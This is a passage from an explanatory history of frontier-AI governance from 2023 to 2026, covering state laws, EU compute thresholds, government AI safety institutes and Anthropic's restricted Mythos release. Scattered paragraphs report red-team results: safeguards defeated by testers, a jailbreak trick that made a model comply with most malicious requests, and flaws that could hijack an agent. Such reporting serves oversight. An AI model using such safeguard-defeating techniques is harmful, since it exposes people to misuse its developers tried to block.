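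AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, including the legislature's findings that the leading developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an "industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently. The norm began among companies, and the state then added a penalty. The law also addresses a problem from the summer of 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks without clear explanations. A large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

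### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments weakened the law by removing a yearly independent audit, a section protecting whistleblowers and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

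Other amendments made the law stricter. They gave a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, and they require large developers to file a statement naming their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a privately held company has to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies yearly third-party audits as the law's main departure from the other two. The law is otherwise close to them, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that all three states now share.

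The spread of these state laws looks more like a cascade than the White House commitments did. New York acted independently at first, but later copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Each state that adopts the template makes it easier for the next to do so, because the same few companies can prepare most of the paperwork once. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). All three were also responding to the absence of a federal law, so imitation is only part of the explanation.

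These laws do not revive the federal duty, because no state requires a developer to announce a training run in advance. Officials may therefore learn of a model only when the company releases it or something goes wrong. The summaries of internal risk and New York's ownership statements provide a little of the information Commerce used to ask for. The United States abandoned the norm of reporting training runs, but states reused the reporting threshold to enforce the newer norm of publishing a safety framework.

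### The European Union's lower threshold

The closest surviving equivalent of the American duty is in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

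In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act defines high-risk systems by their use. The EU did not postpone the separate duties that depend on training computation.

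| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Largest fine | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
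| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file an ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 (audits from January 2028) |

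The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold for being considered large, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. The states probably rely more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

### Criticism of the compute threshold

Critics say both that the threshold misses dangerous models and that it will soon catch too many.

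DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the first complaint. DeepSeek built it on V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula as before, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. Yet R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. A developer can also save computation through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. New York's original bill covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law doesn't mention them.

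Lawmakers have partly addressed this problem. Biden had already set a lower threshold for biological data, which partly answered Newsom's later point about small, specialised models. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by shifting computation from the main run to later training. But the state laws still don't cover a company that matches the performance of frontier models with a thirtieth of the computation.

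The second complaint is that a fixed threshold will come to cover too many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI has already identified 33 models above the lower European threshold. A regulator would then have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier, or keep raising the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes a warning by the researcher Sara Hooker that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

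Raising the threshold is easy if the law provides for it. Biden's order required Commerce to update its definitions regularly, whereas California's department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The revenue test keeps the heavier duties off small companies as training gets cheaper, though it would exempt a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

A more basic reply is that the threshold was only a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes it as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models so that regulators can examine their capabilities. This works well for a reporting duty, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to file some paperwork. The argument is less convincing for a law like SB 1047, which would have imposed expensive safeguards. The threshold also misses dangerous models trained with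 less computation, so computation makes more sense as one trigger among several.

These criticisms don't explain the reversal, although they were made before the federal duty ended. Omaar (2024), for example, objected to the threshold on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. But Trump didn't replace the threshold with a better one, and state legislators who heard similar objections adopted the same threshold anyway.

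### Attempts to override the state laws

Before any of these laws took effect, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

In an executive order that December, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. The order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) singles out laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That could include SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

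Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, so an executive order is not enough. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to set a single national policy (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

None of this had stopped the states by late 2026. California's law is in force. Illinois passed SB 315 four months after the White House framework appeared, and New York had opened registration for large developers by November, according to The Paypers. The Illinois and New York laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

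California and New York have written their laws to allow for a federal one. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both states can let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. If Congress passes a strong standard, much of the norm could survive the loss of the state laws. If Congress preempts those laws without replacing them, companies could drop all the required practices at once, even in states that did not want to repeal them.

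### The AI Diffusion Rule as a test of legal form

Biden's reporting duty rested on an executive order, which a successor can revoke in a day. Another of his policies with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a regulation, and what happened to it suggests what difference it would have made to put the reporting duty in a regulation too.

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. As an interim final rule, it could take effect before the department considered public comments. It sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies faced almost no limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China, could buy none.

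The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). Commerce exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training compute exceeded that threshold, so the effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved, without anyone having to revise the number.

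Companies didn't have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would repeal and replace the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and that its staff would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies therefore never began doing most of what the rule would have required.

Yet a year later the regulation was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury explains that Commerce had suspended the duties of everyone the regulation covered, which goes further than choosing which cases to pursue. The Congressional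 Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Commerce hadn't sent this one.

The decision didn't compel Commerce to enforce anything. But it left exporters open to later enforcement, since the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might view their shipments differently. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports against the rule.

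If Commerce had put its reporting rule into effect in 2024 in the same way, the text would probably have outlasted Trump's first day, and cautious companies might have kept records in case a later government asked for them. A regulation would therefore have made the norm slower to repeal and easier to revive. But the reports themselves would probably have dwindled, because under the proposal Commerce had to send each company its questions.

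The state laws are harder to suspend quietly in this way. Attorneys general enforce them, and voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor. An attorney general could still decline to sue, much as Commerce declined to enforce. But large developers have to publish their frameworks, so anyone could see when one stopped, whereas companies could have stopped sending confidential reports to Commerce without the public noticing.

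## 2023 to 2026: Government AI safety institutes

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended the reporting duty but left the AI Safety Institute in place. The Commerce Department had announced the small institute two days after Biden signed the order. A safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and at least seven more governments followed. Britain has since renamed its institute once, and the United States twice. Neither name now contains the word "safety", but both institutes were still testing new models in 2026.

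### How an institute gets a model and tests it

When the first two institutes opened, neither could demand a model or delay its release, so they needed companies to give them access voluntarily. At a summit in November 2023, the leading companies agreed in principle that governments should test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them, including OpenAI and Meta, had not given the British institute that access. The American institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The companies also benefited, since governments know things about weapons that a private firm can't easily learn.

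A test usually starts with a nearly finished model, sometimes with some safeguards turned off so that testers can see what it can do. The institute runs large sets of questions and tasks, compares the scores with those of older models, and asks specialists to try to defeat the safeguards. The slowest tests measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The institute then sends its results to the developer, which decides how to respond. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American institute, has drafted guidance on uplift tests and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

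The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. The American staff got round Claude's safeguards in most cases. OpenAI's model solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The institutes published their report on Claude four weeks after the model's release, and their report on o1 about two weeks after its release. The findings could inform the companies' decisions about releasing the models, but they didn't allow the public to judge those decisions.

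### Why two institutes appeared within a week

Britain had a head start because it had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he would turn the taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute. Vice President Harris announced the American institute in a speech in London on 1 November, the first day of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak launched the British institute the next day, at the end of the summit.

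Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) traces the American institute to Biden's order, which asked NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. NIST needed people to do that work, so Commerce would probably have created something similar without a summit. But both governments wanted something to announce at the summit, and the United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, had an obvious interest in not leaving the tests to Britain. The two announcements came in the same week, and as with the White House commitments, a shared deadline explains the timing better than a cascade does, although the almost identical names suggest some imitation.

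### The spread to other countries

The later institutes look more like a cascade. Japan opened one in February 2024 and Singapore named one in May. On 21 May, at the second summit, in Seoul, ten governments and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of institutes. If that agreement counts as adoption, governments accepted within seven months of Sunak's announcement that they should have their own experts to test advanced AI.

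The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Canada had launched its institute eight days before, and South Korea opened one a week later. India and France announced theirs at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before a summit in Paris. A government that wanted to take part in these meetings had a reason to create an institute in time for one, which is the concern for legitimacy that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. This incentive also means that the number of institutes overstates how much testing goes on, since some started with small budgets and little access to unreleased models.

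Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025, and the equivalent American body did the same that June. Japan's institute has kept the word, and Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025. On 30 October 2026, the Japanese institute published a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing code for cyberattacks, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The American body has also assessed the model.

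### From a safety summit to an impact summit

The AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their names before the institutes did. Britain called the first one the AI Safety Summit. South Korea called the second the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

At the Paris AI summit, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the American delegation did not include the US AI Safety Institute. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement. Britain said it declined because the statement did not sufficiently address national security and global governance, so its refusal wasn't a rejection of safety.

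Companies' summit promises also became less demanding. In Seoul, they made commitments that could require them to hold back a dangerous model. In New Delhi, they promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These steps are useful, but neither could require a company to hold back a model.

The hosts had their own reasons for widening the agenda. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to benefit from AI. Some of the original work continued under the name "safety". The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific review of AI's risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and editions of this review, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits.

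In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members kept working together and have since published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring and evaluating AI.

### Britain chooses "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected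 that the new remit left out bias.

The institute's other work grew. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. That December it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested since 2023. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on after the change of name, and the government signed a new cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the day it announced the change.

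Kyle had said in November 2024 that he would write the companies' testing agreements into law and make the institute more independent of ministers. The renaming did neither, and the institute remained part of a government department, with no statute of its own to protect it.

### The United States chooses "standards and innovation"

The American institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because it did not depend on that order alone. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, an agency that Congress created, and in 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary on both sides, so they imposed no requirement that the new president could cancel.

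The institute's first director left in February 2025. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. In March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement for researchers in the institute's consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

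In May the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the body's name, according to an Axios headline, and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. But on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the same statement he promised that AI would remain secure by national security standards, and Carvao (2025) called the two promises somewhat contradictory. Carvao thought the administration had kept its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

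CAISI stayed within NIST (2025) and could still make voluntary agreements with companies. It was to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also gave it new jobs, including looking for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and resisting what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

The 2024 agreements continued to produce results. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

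CAISI's published model tests changed more. Before June 2025 the institute had reported on unreleased American models. The later assessments NIST lists are of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. The first of these reports found that, when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026) was more favourable. The model appeared harder to manipulate than other open-weight Chinese models, although anyone who runs their own copy can get round its safeguards.

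Some of this shift has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needs no permission to test them and has no trade secrets to protect. British staff also took part in testing Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers, among other things, the model's ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But the reports also suit a government that wants customers to prefer American AI.

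### When CAISI became CAISSI

The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, almost a year after the institute did. The centre was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST doesn't give the day of this change. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on 12 October. The change probably came between those dates, and most likely near the start, because NIST applied the order to its general page on AI within a day. That page, first published in 2017 and now called *Super intelligence*, was last edited on 30 September.

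This renaming changed the center's listed duties very little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives almost the same duties that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* listed for CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 | United States, autumn 2026 |
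| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Chair stayed, new team on crime | First director had left four months earlier | No permanent director since July, three senior officials due to move |
| Budget | £100 million to start in 2023, roughly $80 million a year by 2026 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million a year |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry before and after | Part of NIST before and after | Still part of NIST |
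| Company agreements | Voluntary, with a new one signed that day | 2024 agreements remained in use | Voluntary agreements still in the remit |
| Published tests | Continued, with a report on more than 30 models | Moved from unreleased American models to Chinese ones | Chinese models, plus guidance on testing |

### Renaming or weakening

Britain mostly just renamed its institute. The institute dropped some subjects, but it kept its money and its access to models, and it began funding more research on how to control advanced AI. In June 2025 the United States both renamed and weakened its centre. The centre continued its tests, but its remit narrowed and the public learned less about the models that most Americans use.

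Supporters of a narrow remit can point out that the institute still exists. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the June 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Every government wants to know whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. American politicians disagree bitterly about whether a government should measure bias, so an institute that avoids the issue has fewer opponents.

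The institute may not have had to drop the word "safety" to survive. Only weeks earlier, the administration had considered a name that kept the word, and Axios reported that both Republicans and Democrats had seen the institute as important. Its usefulness to national security probably protected it more than its new name did.

The narrower remit's list of "demonstrable risks" also left out harms that already affect people, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants or tenants, even though these are easier to demonstrate than a biological attack. The list is only a set of examples, so CAISSI could still study these harms, but its staff have no instruction to do so and little money to spare. The list doesn't mention loss of control over an AI system either, though the centre has come closer to that subject with new guidance on preparing for incidents during training and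 testing.

The narrower remits probably stopped little testing. The joint tests of 2024 covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of safeguards, but not discrimination. The new remits mainly cut research and guidance, including the consortium's work on fairness. Other government bodies can enforce laws against discrimination, but few can test whether an unreleased model could help with weapons. This makes a specialised institute easier to defend, provided that those other bodies enforce the laws.

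### Who the American centre answers to

CAISSI's more serious problems began before it was last renamed. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

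The White House has meanwhile become more involved. In October, the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters's summary of the story, a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

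On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some critics fear the administration could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

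The Information and the Associated Press both relied mainly on unnamed officials, but their accounts are consistent. Neither reports that anyone changed a finding. The centre was never independent in the way a court is, since it has always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. It was separated from the White House mostly by custom, with its technical staff working inside an agency known for measurement. An informal reporting line can remove that separation without a new law, a new order or a change to the centre's name.

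The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. The halt seems to have been partial, or at least temporary, because NIST's own list includes guidance issued under the CAISSI name and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. But the list includes no new report like those on Claude and o1 in 2024. A June 2026 executive order made early government access to new models a larger part of American policy, so more could depend on tests whose results the public doesn't see. A detailed CAISSI report that embarrassed a leading American laboratory would be good evidence that the centre's staff can still speak freely.

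## April to August 2026: Restricted release and government testing before release

On 7 April 2026, seven years after GPT-2, a leading laboratory again withheld a model from the public when announcing it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with extra safeguards. By then President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, had signed his own order setting up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. Later in June, his administration forced Anthropic's newest models offline and limited the launch of OpenAI's.

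### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic described these flaws only after the software's maintainers had fixed them.

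The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, it produced 181 working exploits in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. This jump is more worrying than the number of flaws it found, because finding flaws also helps defenders, while working exploits help attackers most.

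Under Project Glasswing, eleven named partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. For unrepaired flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that could later prove what it had known in April without revealing the flaws then.

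Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Later in April OpenAI also limited access to two specialised models, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

By early June Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The law firm Jones Walker writes that the administration blocked an expansion on 30 April. If so, officials were influencing who could use the model a month before any order gave them a role.

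### Fable 5 opens the model to the public

On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a conversation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners.

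Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately overcautious, so they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't rule out such techniques, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers first.

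This was a return to normal practice. According to The Decoder, after GPT-2 the industry had replaced staged release with testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. But Anthropic still restricted access to the version without cyber safeguards. On 6 October it announced three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work.

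### How Mythos compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of danger | Convincing samples of text | Thousands of software flaws, some already repaired |
| Who got access first | The public got a weak version, four research partners got stronger ones | Selected companies and software maintainers got the full model |
| Time until a rival came close | 189 days to a public copy of the same size | Perhaps 80 days, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
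| Income from restricted access | None | Partners pay once their credits run out |
| What ended the restriction | Similar models were public, and OpenAI saw little misuse | New safeguards, though the version without them stays restricted |
| Time until full public release | 264 days | 63 days, with safeguards |

The evidence was much better in 2026 than in 2019. OpenAI had to guess what people might do with fluent text, whereas the maintainers of OpenBSD could look at the flaw Mythos had found and repair it. The comparison with responsible disclosure therefore fits better in 2026, because each week of restricted access gave defenders time to fix something. But Anthropic expected that work to take years, so nine weeks can't have been enough, and the case for the June release depended on the safeguards.

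OpenAI's partners with access to GPT-2 were mostly academics studying how it might cause harm, while Glasswing's were mainly companies securing their own products. Glasswing's approach probably protected more people, since so many rely on those products. It also gave large firms a head start over smaller ones, although maintainers of open-source software could apply for access.

It is harder to judge how quickly rivals caught up. On 9 June Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, and the government thought the model risky enough to limit its launch. This suggests that Anthropic's lead was a matter of months, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 equalled Mythos. Two students could copy GPT-2 with donated computing, but only a few well-known companies could build a rival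 to Mythos in 2026, which made it easier for a government to influence them.

Anthropic also had more to gain than OpenAI did in 2019. It priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, but still twice as much as Opus 4.8. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. An Anthropic executive told her that the timing reflected the company's greater confidence in its safeguards. That may be true, but Anthropic also had other reasons to hurry, since it was about to go public and a rival's launch was approaching.

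### Was the danger a sales pitch?

Simon Willison, the developer who wrote about GPT-2's fifth anniversary, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". According to Jones Walker, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had made a political version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would suit it.

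Willison nevertheless thought Anthropic's caution was justified this time, and The Decoder cites supporting evidence from outside the company. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had been worthless until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI tools in general, some of them already on sale. Their experience supports the claim that AI had become dangerous in this way, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos was uniquely dangerous.

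The announcement was surely good publicity, but the flaws were real, and the administration's reaction is perhaps better evidence of that. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Officials had no wish to advertise Anthropic's products, and most disliked regulating AI, yet they took the danger seriously enough to change policy.

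### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for testing, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

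Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had phoned the president to object. According to their account, he said some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory licensing and slow American companies down.

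Others wanted the government to do more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The cancelled draft, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost the same as the signed order, although Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described it as stricter. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says some in the industry had wanted 14 days and that the final version also gave the commerce secretary a role.

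The clause disclaiming any compulsory licence is identical in both texts. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for that clause, and that Sacks had kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. If so, they had won those points before the May draft, and the cancellation mainly gained them a shorter review.

The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with four steps:

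- Agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can prepare their defences.

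The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait more than 30 days. Much of the rest of the order deals with the government's own computers and a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It also notes that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, asks who decides when government testers and a developer disagree about a flaw, since 30 days leaves little time to settle the dispute and fix the flaw. Because the threshold is secret, engineers without a security clearance may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

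### The government intervenes in two launches

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a government export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

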